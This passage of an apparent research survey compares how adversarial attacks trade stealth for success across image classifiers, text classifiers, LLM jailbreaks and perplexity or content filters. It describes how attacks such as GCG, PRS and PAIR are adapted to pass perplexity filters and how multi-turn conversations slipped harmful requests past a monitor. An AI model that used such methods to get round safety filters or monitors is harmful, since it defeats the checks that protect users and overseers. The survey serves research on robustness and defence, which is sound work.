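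The resulting images of digits both fooled a classifier hardened against small pixel changes and kept their intended label 80% of the time. When people were asked to pick the generated image out of ten, they missed it about 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if it were perfectly realistic. The success rate and the miss rate were both 10 points higher against an ordinary classifier, so the attack was both less successful and less realistic against the tougher target.

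Recent papers on diffusion-model attacks often claim to improve both success and stealth. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, report state-of-the-art success and image quality. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a success rate of 88.0%, against 59.5% for ACA, an earlier diffusion attack. Their images also stayed closer to the originals, with an LPIPS distance of 0.23 against 0.37. These results compare different methods, so they don't show how making one method's changes less visible affects its success rate.

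Jiang and colleagues used the same seed images and substitute model throughout this comparison, but the effort differed because their method first fine-tunes the generator on each image to preserve its appearance. Within their method, more steps of attack guidance still raised success but worsened image quality and took longer.

The results also depend heavily on access to the model. One version of the attack adjusts the encoded image. Another adjusts the encoded text description and keeps the result much closer to the original (LPIPS 0.09 instead of 0.23). Against the model used to build the attack, the text version succeeded 99.5% of the time and the image version 99.7%. Against models the attacker had not used, the text version succeeded 62.1% of the time and the image version 88.0%. A paper that tested only with full access could therefore accurately report that stealth barely lowers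 the success rate, even though stealth would lower it much more for an attacker without that access.

These judgements of appearance come from formulas, whereas *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 346 people. It tested six attacks with no fixed limit on pixel changes, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. All six attacked the same hardened classifier with the same 2,966 images. People rated the successful results, mixed with untouched photographs, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The last column of the table multiplies each attack's success rate by the share of its images that OpenAI's GPT-4o did not rate as modified.

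| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Mean rating by people | GPT-4o rated as modified | Fooled the classifier and passed GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 94.7% | 4.9% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 88.7% | 5.1% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 61.4% | 16.5% |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 90.2% | 3.0% |
| SemAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 89.1% | 1.5% |
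| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 29.5% | 5.7% |

None of the attacks came close to passing as unmodified. Even for AdvPP, the gap between altered and real images was 1.1 points, well above the 0.2 that Fazlija and colleagues would have accepted. A combined score from eight automated measures ranked NCF best for image quality, although people found it the least convincing of the six attacks. This is a good reason to distrust claims that an attack looks natural when they rest on such measures.

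Less visible attacks seem to succeed less often in Fazlija and colleagues' results, as expected, although they conclude that success doesn't correlate with imperceptibility. The most successful attack was the most visible, and the least successful was the least visible. The rank correlation between success and visibility is 0.83, or 0.71 if visibility means the gap between ratings of altered and real images. Six attacks are too few to be sure, and each ran with the settings from its original paper instead of an equal amount of search.

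With GPT-4o as the detector, ACA had the most joint successes by a wide margin, at 16.5%, though it was neither the most effective attack nor the stealthiest. GPT-4o rated only images that had already fooled the classifier, so the last column doesn't assume that detection and success are independent. However, ACA's images only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract form, so some of the classifier answers counted as errors may not be errors.

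## What happens to text attacks when meaning and grammar must be preserved?

A text attack has to replace whole words because it can't change a word slightly, so text has no equivalent of the pixel budget. The new word may change the meaning, break the grammar or sound odd. Morris and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate falls when it has to avoid these problems.

They sort the constraints on altered text into four kinds. *Semantics* requires the text to keep its meaning, and the "winter's day" version of Shakespeare's line fails this test. *Grammaticality* rules out new mistakes, such as "Shall I compares thee". *Overlap* limits how many characters may differ, which excludes a version full of digits and stray symbols even if a patient reader could decode it. *Non-suspicion* requires that readers not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical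 enough, but it fails this last constraint because readers would notice that the wording isn't Shakespeare's.

### How TextFooler picks its words

The attack they studied most closely was TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the target model's predictions and confidence scores. It first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls.

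TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 neighbours from a numerical map of word meanings, built so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech and those that would change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate program called a sentence encoder. If any remaining candidate flips the label, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original, and stops. Otherwise, it makes the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

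Both checks use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. The paper gives 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement, but Morris and colleagues give 0.5 for the attack they tested.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. A small check used two human judges for each task. On single sentences from film reviews, the judges gave altered and original versions the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar).

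Morris and colleagues suspected that the question about similarity was too easy, because two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning. So they asked ten people per text whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. One of TextFooler's successful attacks changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

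A grammar checker found more mistakes in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When people judged whether single sentences were real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's sentences as altered, along with 19% of the untouched ones.

### Success under strict limits

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. They set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, based on ratings of word pairs. For whole sentences, they used a different encoder from TextFooler's, tried minimums from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98. They also rejected any swap that introduced a mistake the grammar checker could find.

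The table gives the share of seeds on which the attack fooled BERT. The last three columns come from runs with one of the three strict limits removed. SNLI and MNLI consist of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Seeds | Original TextFooler | All strict limits | No word limit | No sentence limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
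| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

Requiring attacks to preserve meaning and grammar cut their success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. The altered texts did improve. Average ratings for preserving meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review collections, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%, closer to chance. In one film review, the original attack changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while the strict one changed it to "clever traits", which also fooled the model. Usually, though, the strict attack found no wording that worked. In ten randomly chosen attempts printed by Morris and colleagues, the original attack succeeded nine times and the strict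 one once.

The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success the most. Without it, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than the original TextFooler, even with the strict limit on sentence similarity. IMDB reviews average 215 words, so one bad word swap probably changes the encoding of the whole text very little.

Adding the grammar check to the other two limits lowered success by less than two points on every collection, because an attack restricted to close synonyms introduces few mistakes for the check to catch. A grammar check alone would have rejected many of the IMDB reviews altered by the original TextFooler, since more than half of them contained new mistakes.

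### An advance that came from looser limits

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat GeneticAttack, with 95.8% success against 70.0% on SNLI and a smaller lead on IMDB. TextFooler searches by changing one word at a time without revisiting earlier changes, whereas GeneticAttack evolves a population of altered texts over many generations. The attacks also had different constraints on word substitutions, with GeneticAttack requiring a word similarity of at least 0.75.

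Morris and colleagues ran both searches on the same 1,000 film-review sentences under the same limits. GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often in both comparisons, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though the second gap is small enough to be chance. TextFooler's search had looked better because its looser limits counted more attempts as successes.

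Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, compared with four at most for changing the search. A new attack's ten-point improvement over an old one is therefore almost meaningless unless both were tested under the same constraints. GeneticAttack's search sent the model more than 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's, so the rerun doesn't show which search is better for an attacker who can make only a few queries.

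### Keeping the meaning or keeping the label

Similarity scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgement, so the strict limits may have lowered the success rate more than necessary. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection. Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds at which people agree on average, which excludes every acceptable swap that scores lower. An attacker who reads the candidates could keep those swaps, so the highest attainable success rate is probably above the 5% to 15% in the table.

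Even so, Hauser and colleagues were harsher about the attacks themselves. They showed people individual swaps with a few words of context and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". If each swap is acceptable with probability $p$, and swaps are independent, all $i$ swaps in an attack are acceptable with probability $p^i$. With $p$ = 0.24, that is 5.8% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Averaged over the number of swaps each attack made, this gives a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler's successes, and as little as 1% for the worst of the other three attacks they examined.

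They consider this estimate generous, partly because readers tend to be less forgiving of several changes than of one. But it could also be too low, since acceptable swaps may cluster in the same texts, which would make more attacks valid throughout than the formula predicts. The estimate also describes TextFooler, which wasn't designed to meet this standard. It stops at the first success that passes its own loose checks, so it may have missed a better one.

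The same experiments show that a tight limit can sharply reduce success without protecting meaning. BERT-Attack and BAE both use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence. BERT-Attack requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2 and succeeded on 79% of news items, while BAE requires 0.936 and succeeded on 14%. But people rated BAE's swaps the worst, and only 3% of them reached "somewhat agree". "Good" and "bad" fit the same gaps, and a sentence encoder may barely distinguish them. A limit on word similarity was again the one that mattered. When Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to BERT-Attack, its success on news items fell to 21%.

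Attacks look much better if readers only have to reach the same overall verdict. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about successful outputs of nine word-swap attacks on film and business reviews. Readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of the originals. The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly worse than for the originals, and 55.4% for BAE, little better than chance. These results are compatible with the 4% estimate because readers would reject "clever smithereens" as a paraphrase of "clever bits" but could still tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

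How much success an attacker loses by keeping the text valid therefore depends heavily on what the attacker needs to preserve. Someone who wants a hostile review counted as praise can accept some clumsy words, but someone spreading a particular false story needs its details to stay intact.

TextFooler did worse at avoiding suspicion. Readers thought a computer had altered 61.5% of its texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Between 24% and 39% of its successful texts must therefore have both kept their label and passed as human writing, depending on how often both failures occurred in the same text. Clarity strongly influenced suspicion. Across all nine attacks, readers suspected 87% of the texts whose meaning they found unclear and 26% of those they found very clear.

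Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar mistakes do not explain suspicion, because readers suspected 73.0% of the altered texts without mistakes and only 44.6% of those with them. The figures may be the wrong way round. The researchers asked whether a text *respects* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no mistakes, but they seem to have reported "yes" as meaning that it had some. If the published reading is right, people also noticed fewer mistakes as an attack changed more words, even though a grammar checker found more.

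People find the constraints hard to satisfy too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 crowdworkers swapped words in IMDB reviews while watching the classifier's response. They fooled it on 86% of reviews when any swap was allowed, but on 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar, even though they had more practice by then.

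Other readers then found that only 58% of those constrained successes kept their original sentiment, so the attack fooled the classifier while preserving sentiment on roughly 28% of all reviews. On the same reviews, TextFooler fooled the classifier 99.4% of the time, and 93% of its successes kept their sentiment. However, it used about 500 queries per success, while the human attackers used about 11.

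Newer word-swap attacks still often fail to preserve meaning and fluency. In tests of *LBA* (2026) and four rival attacks on film-review sentences, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 61% to 66% of the altered texts as keeping their meaning and 28% to 38% as fluent. Some papers still report high success rates, such as *SEP-Attack* (2026), with 97.9% against one target on IMDB. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still measures meaning with the same sentence encoder that BAE's swaps had passed.

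### Rewriting the whole text

Morris and colleagues tested synonym swaps against BERT, a small model by current standards. They expected better paraphrasing programs to make more attacks possible, but did not settle how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning. Being free to use any acceptable paraphrase should help the attacker, since every acceptable synonym swap is also a paraphrase.

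Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to rewrite the texts. One model explains why the target classified a text correctly, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how close the result is to the original. This cycle repeats up to eight times. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the rewrites fooled the classifier on 97% of hateful posts, 75% of toxic comments, 65% of false news claims and about half of spam messages. An older method based largely on typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrase succeeded on about 1% at best, even with its quality filters off. A perplexity detector set to flag 1% of ordinary texts missed at least 95% of the new rewrites.

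Here the more natural attack was also far more successful, but Sultana and colleagues had used a language model to check whether the meaning survived. When they read the rewritten texts themselves, they found hateful posts that had become milder, spam that had lost its links and phone numbers, and false claims with invented scenarios added. In a simpler version of the attack, Meta's Llama 3 gave high similarity scores to short fragments of the original. A classifier is right to pass a rewritten post that is no longer hateful, so the 97% success rate includes an unknown number of false successes.

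Research on hate-speech detectors suggests the same. In *HateBench* (2025), people judged that 71% to 100% of altered posts were still hateful, except for those from its paraphrase attack. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments. Word swaps again had the highest success rates, while paraphrases were the most fluent but the least faithful to the original meaning. Of ten paraphrases aimed at Google's Perspective detector, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful. These samples are tiny. The paraphrasing model was also small, and a stronger one might do better, unless its safety training led it to soften the text too.

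Attackers who only want to disguise who wrote a text don't face that difficulty. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) rewrites machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human-written, using one detector's scores to guide the choice of words. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, a second detector that the attack had not used caught 62% of texts after ordinary paraphrasing and 14% after guided paraphrasing. GPT-4o's rating of the writing quality fell only from 4.75 to 4.48, although this rating doesn't establish that the meaning survived.

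None of these studies reran its paraphrase attack under looser and stricter limits calibrated by people, so we can't yet compare how much preserving meaning lowers the success of these attacks with the 71 to 88 point drop for TextFooler. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) includes the most careful human check. The target was a classifier trained to tell true personal stories from invented ones. Llama 3.3 and several hundred people each had up to ten attempts to rewrite a story so that the classifier changed its answer.

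Separate raters judged whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals, but those written by people did worse, and Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. A rewrite could still pass this check if it changed details that the summary left out.

Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people. It made only 4.2% of the true stories pass as invented, while people managed 52.2%. Much of this had little to do with strategy, because the classifier tended to label Llama's ordinary prose as truthful. When Llama paraphrased the invented stories once, with no mention of deception, 35% passed as true, compared with 54% on its first attempt to fool the classifier. Llama's natural style therefore helped it pass invented stories as true, but made it very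 hard to pass true stories as invented.

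## Does a readable jailbreak work less often than gibberish?

The first widely used automatic jailbreaks didn't try to make sense, since a jailbreak has no bystander to fool. GCG, a method from 2023, adds about 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request and uses the target model's gradients to choose tokens that make a compliant answer more likely. The search doesn't favour real words, so the added text is typically a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation, which a program can easily recognise. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite a finding that nearly 90% of GCG's strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

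A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity exceeds a set limit. For a text of $n$ tokens, the formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If each has a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity is 5,000.

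Because the formula averages over the whole text, gibberish can be harder to detect in a long prompt. If 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000 follow 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 316. With 180 ordinary tokens instead of 20, the prompt's perplexity is only about 35. Some filters therefore check short stretches of the prompt separately.

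Two papers from 2024 differ on how readability affects a jailbreak's success. *Don't Say No* (2024) agreed with an earlier conclusion that attacks on well-defended models such as Llama 2 could not both have low perplexity and succeed. A survey, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), reasoned that low-perplexity prompts succeed more often because filters are less likely to catch them. Both could be right, because the survey's claim covers getting past a filter as well as getting the target model to comply, while the other covers only compliance.

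### The cost of a filter to one attack

Papers often demonstrate the advantage of fluency by testing gibberish attacks against a filter they weren't designed to evade. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), for example, a rival method that favours fluent text kept a 26% success rate under a perplexity filter, while three methods without such a preference fell to 0%. An attacker who knew about the filter would change how they searched for prompts to account for it.

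Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, made that change for five attacks. Their filter needs no neural network. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and Reddit posts, and estimated the probability of each token from the one before it:

$$P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}.$$

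Here $C$ is the number of occurrences, with one added to every pair's count so that unseen pairs don't have zero probability. The filter computes the perplexity of each run of eight tokens and rejects the prompt if any exceeds 38,276. In natural text, 99.9% of runs stay below this limit. The same filter works for every target model and uses almost no compute, and researchers can look up which word pairs made a prompt suspicious.

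Boreiko and colleagues tested ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests, giving each model a system prompt instructing it to be safe. The success rates below are shares of requests, averaged over the models, and another language model judged whether each attack succeeded. They adapted attacks mostly by discarding any candidate text that the filter would reject.

| Attack | What it writes | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
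|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Gibberish ending, inside a fixed template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Gibberish ending | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Readable opening | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Reworded request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Fluent ending | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper gives 9% for GCG with the filter and no adaptation, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 1%.)

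The filter appears to defeat both gibberish attacks, PRS and GCG, unless they are adapted to it. PRS is a random search that keeps a change if it makes the desired answer more likely. Adaptation limited the drop in success rate to 7 percentage points for PRS and 4 for GCG. Adapting PRS also raised its typical computation by about half on the smaller Llama 2 model.

The filter reduced attack success much more on some models than on others. PRS's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on the smaller Llama 2, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1. Boreiko and colleagues found that the unconstrained attack on Llama 3.1 already used fairly common word pairs, so the filter ruled out few of its choices. They suggest that Meta may have trained this model to resist gibberish.

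The differences between methods are much larger than the drop in success caused by the filter. Even after adaptation, PRS succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 10% to 19% for the three methods designed to be readable. Boreiko and colleagues rightly conclude that PRS was the stronger method under the same constraint. But this doesn't show that readability causes the gap, because the methods also differ in their templates and searches. PRS surrounds the request with a hand-written template and uses the target's token probabilities. PAIR asks a second language model to reword the request, so its success depends on how well that model writes. In this test, that model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and it had three rounds.

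### The filter still lets gibberish through

The limit of 38,276 is so lenient that text can be slightly less predictable than random tokens and still pass. Boreiko and colleagues split text with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 32,000 corresponds to picking the next token at random from that vocabulary. The unadapted PRS endings fail because they contain pairs that rarely or never occur in the trillion tokens, which gives them a median perplexity of about 12 million.

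Adaptation brought the median down to about 36,000, just inside the limit. The new endings contain more everyday words but still make no sense, and Llama 2 itself gave them a median perplexity of about 56,000. The 7-point drop therefore comes from avoiding the strangest word pairs, and requiring a readable sentence could lower the success rate much more.

A stricter filter greatly reduced the attack's success rate. On the first 50 requests, PRS succeeded against the smaller Llama 2 model 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with the standard one. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS succeeded roughly 25% of the time at most. This is good evidence of a trade-off, because the attack, the target and the requests stayed the same. The true drop may be smaller, since a better search might find prompts that PRS missed. The stricter limit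 also has a drawback for the defender, because it rejects about one in twenty pieces of harmless text.

Boreiko and colleagues also tried filters based on the target model's own perplexity, which takes into account much more context than a word pair. PRS again reached 62%, but used about 4.5 times as much computation as it did against the word-pair filter, even with an earlier stopping point. They infer that earlier researchers had judged models secure when a successful attack only needed more computation. This weakens the 2024 claim about Llama 2 but doesn't quite refute it, because the filter allowed a perplexity of up to 5,000 for short runs of tokens, far higher than that of ordinary prose.

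In *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts*, Hsu, Su and Chen (2025) built a small set of endings that work for many different requests. To make the endings more fluent, they added a step that prefers candidates with low perplexity, rather than only excluding the most improbable ones. On one Llama 2 and one Llama 3 model, the share of requests with at least one success in ten tries then fell by more than 10 percentage points. Strengthening the preference further lowered both perplexity and the success rate.

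Starting from a readable, hand-written template mostly raised success and lowered perplexity. Part of the original loss may therefore have come from starting the search with poor text. The template itself may also account for much of the improvement, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss how far their results depend on the starting text.

### Fluent attacks differ widely in success

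Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, ran dozens of jailbreak methods against 20 models and measured the prompts' perplexity for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They conclude that effectiveness does not correlate with stealth. The table lists the eleven methods for which they report perplexity. Success is the share of requests where a judge model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score.

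| Method | General approach | Perplexity | Success on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqAR | Invented characters | 4.18 | 25.0% |
| ICA | Example dialogues | 5.18 | 14.0% |
| CodeAttack | Request presented as code | 5.43 | 22.0% |
| DrAttack | Request split into parts | 7.09 | 32.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Search for varied prompts | 11.88 | 0.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutated templates | 14.35 | 11.0% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation run by several agents | 14.89 | 75.5% |
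| Mousetrap | Nested reasoning steps | 17.01 | 97.5% |
| Crescendo | Gradual conversation | 22.48 | 32.5% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewording | 23.63 | 38.5% |
| FlipAttack | Reordered characters | 412.15 | 13.5% |

For these eleven methods, the rank correlation between perplexity and success is 0.28. Without FlipAttack it rises to 0.58, which would mean that less fluent methods tended to succeed more. The correlation depends too much on one method to support a general rule. Wang and colleagues do not report a coefficient of their own.

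A correlation across methods can't show the best trade-off between readability and success that one attacker could achieve. GPTFuzzer made 9,705 model calls in this experiment, while some other methods used a small fraction of its computation. Ten of the eleven methods also have perplexities below 25, and the tests included no endings optimised with gradients. The comparison is therefore almost entirely among fluent prompts, and it shows that they can be very weak or very strong.

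PAIR illustrates how much the model writing the prompts matters. It succeeded on 13% of requests in Boreiko and colleagues' tests on small models. Wang and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V3.2 instead of Mixtral to write the prompts, measured 38.5% against GPT-5.2, a far more advanced target. The judges and other settings also differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier low scores of readable methods are probably a poor guide to how well prompts written by a current language model would work.

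### Results on current models

By 2026, readable attacks had worked better than gibberish against the most advanced models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of Anthropic's models mentioned earlier, used 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it.

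| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search over reworded requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed transformations, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Comparing the tree search with a fixed transformation isn't fair, because the tree search adapts to the target's replies and tries several prompts for each request. The persuasive rewording is a better comparison because it uses no feedback. It got one try per request, while the fixed transformations got six, which Franco counted as separate attempts. When those six are counted together, the transformations succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The persuasive rewording still succeeded more often on both models, but only two or three times as often.

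Some of those fixed transformations are readable role-play or encyclopaedia templates, so the comparison doesn't fully separate readable from unreadable text. Franco did not test optimised gibberish. The attacker in this study saw only the models' replies, not the gradients that GCG uses or the token probabilities that PRS uses.

Two studies of open models suggest that working gibberish has become harder to find. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG's success fell with size across three models, from half a billion to 20 billion parameters. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) tested a faster variant on Google's Gemma 3 family and found negligible success at 12 billion parameters. The first study compared models from three different developers, and the second produced only one ending per long run because of the computation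 required, so neither can separate the effect of size from other causes, such as better safety training or too little search.

The best recent comparison that changes little besides the kind of text involves a different sort of attack. In *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make a model write at enormous length, which wastes the provider's computing power. The search works on lists of random numbers, which a second program turns into prompts. An older version of this second program picks each token independently and produces gibberish. Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced it with a language model that turns the same kind of random numbers into much more natural text.

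Researchers estimated how often random gibberish and random natural prompts would trigger an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. Gibberish gave higher estimates on most of the ten targets, but lower ones on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the gibberish estimates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about 40 times less prone to this failure than GPT-5.4, but with natural prompts the two were within a factor of 1.6. The two kinds of prompt differed slightly in length, and the gibberish estimates came from an earlier study.

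These estimates describe typical prompts, but an attacker wants the best one. Al-Lawati and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, using an optimising search on three open models with the same limit on generated tokens for both kinds of text. The search made comparable progress with both kinds. For this goal, at least, using natural text seems to have put the attacker at little disadvantage. A jailbreak may be harder to write naturally, because it has to convey a request that developers trained the model to refuse.

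### Low perplexity is not the same as stealth

Boreiko and colleagues' filter passed 299 of their 300 harmful requests in the original English. When they translated the requests, it rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but none of the Chinese. The filter uses perplexity, which measures how unusual the wording is compared with the text the filter is based on, so a harmless request in Finnish can score higher than a harmful one in English.

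A harmful request may get past the target model without any disguise. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unchanged harmful request, and a language model judged that half of the requests succeeded at least once.

Unnatural text can also have low perplexity. CodeAttack presents the request as program code, yet its score of 5.43 puts it among the most fluent methods in *OpenRT*. Code and long, repetitive templates both have many predictable parts. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe another distortion. A model may split a rare character into several tokens, and the first makes the rest easy to predict. This lowers the per-token average for gibberish full of rare characters. The researchers avoid the problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

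Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on 100 readable jailbreaks, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and their perplexity was within or below the range of harmless prompts. The paper counts 346 successful jailbreaks that passed the filter, out of 3,000 records, but those records reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds. Most attempts failed even with no defence, as four of the six models refused every prompt and the other two complied with 24 and 56.

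A content filter checks for harmful meaning, so an attacker has to hide the prompt's intent from it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) separates linguistic stealth, meaning fluent and grammatical text, from semantic stealth, meaning that the harmful intent isn't apparent. It found a trade-off between the two in existing jailbreaks. Fluent prompts tended to leave the intent visible to a safety classifier, while methods that hid the intent produced awkward text. One cipher-based method had a grammar-error score of about 161. Perplexity measures only linguistic stealth, so it can't show how well these attacks hide their intent.

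Detection by meaning may also depend on which attacks succeed. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested several filters and found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was generally the best at detecting jailbreaks. Most of the six attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against two Llama models, but the prompts that did succeed were more likely to pass the filters. If detection does depend on success in this way, multiplying an attack's success rate by its average chance of evading detection would underestimate how often it does both on those models.

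An attacker can hide a harmful request in fluent text by spreading it over several harmless-looking messages. Pratap and colleagues ran 6,000 such conversations, each with a monitor that checked the whole exchange after every message. The attack succeeded in 42% of the conversations, and in 37% it succeeded without an alarm. The monitor flagged only 12% of the successful conversations and 15% of the unsuccessful ones. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, gave a harmful answer in 76% of its conversations. The researchers had to choose the monitor's alarm rule themselves, and a better rule might catch more attacks. A perplexity score would help little, though, because every message is ordinary English.

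## What does it cost when malware or network traffic must still work?

A target model processes a gibberish jailbreak like any other prompt, but malware and network attacks must still work after they are changed to evade detection. A program that no longer runs is useless to the attacker, even if it looks harmless to a detector.

Many detectors classify a program or traffic using only a feature vector, a list of numbers that software computes from it. For a web page, these numbers might include the length of its address, the share of its links that are empty and the share that lead to other sites. A researcher can use an attack designed for images to adjust the numbers until the classifier's answer changes, but a page with the new numbers may not be possible. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing page, a fake page that steals passwords. The altered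 vector is impossible because 100% of the links are empty while 20% lead to other sites, and a yes-or-no feature has the value 0.5.

Researchers call the set of possible vectors the *feature space* and the set of real objects the *problem space*. A success rate measured in feature space may include many attacks that nobody could carry out.

### Four conditions and a side effect

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formally describe the gap between changing an object's features and changing the object itself. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a vector $x=\varphi(z)$. An attacker can set each pixel of an image directly, but usually can't run the mapping backwards for software, because many programs share a vector and some vectors belong to no program. The attacker therefore has to change the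 program through a series of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ and check which features result.

The changed object must meet four kinds of constraint:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker is able to make. Adding code to a program, for example, is less likely to break it than removing some.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does what it did before. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the tester chooses a set of tests that both must pass.
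- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one. Testers often need human judges to check this.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack survives whatever happens to the object before classification, such as the removal of unused code. JPEG compression plays the same part for images.

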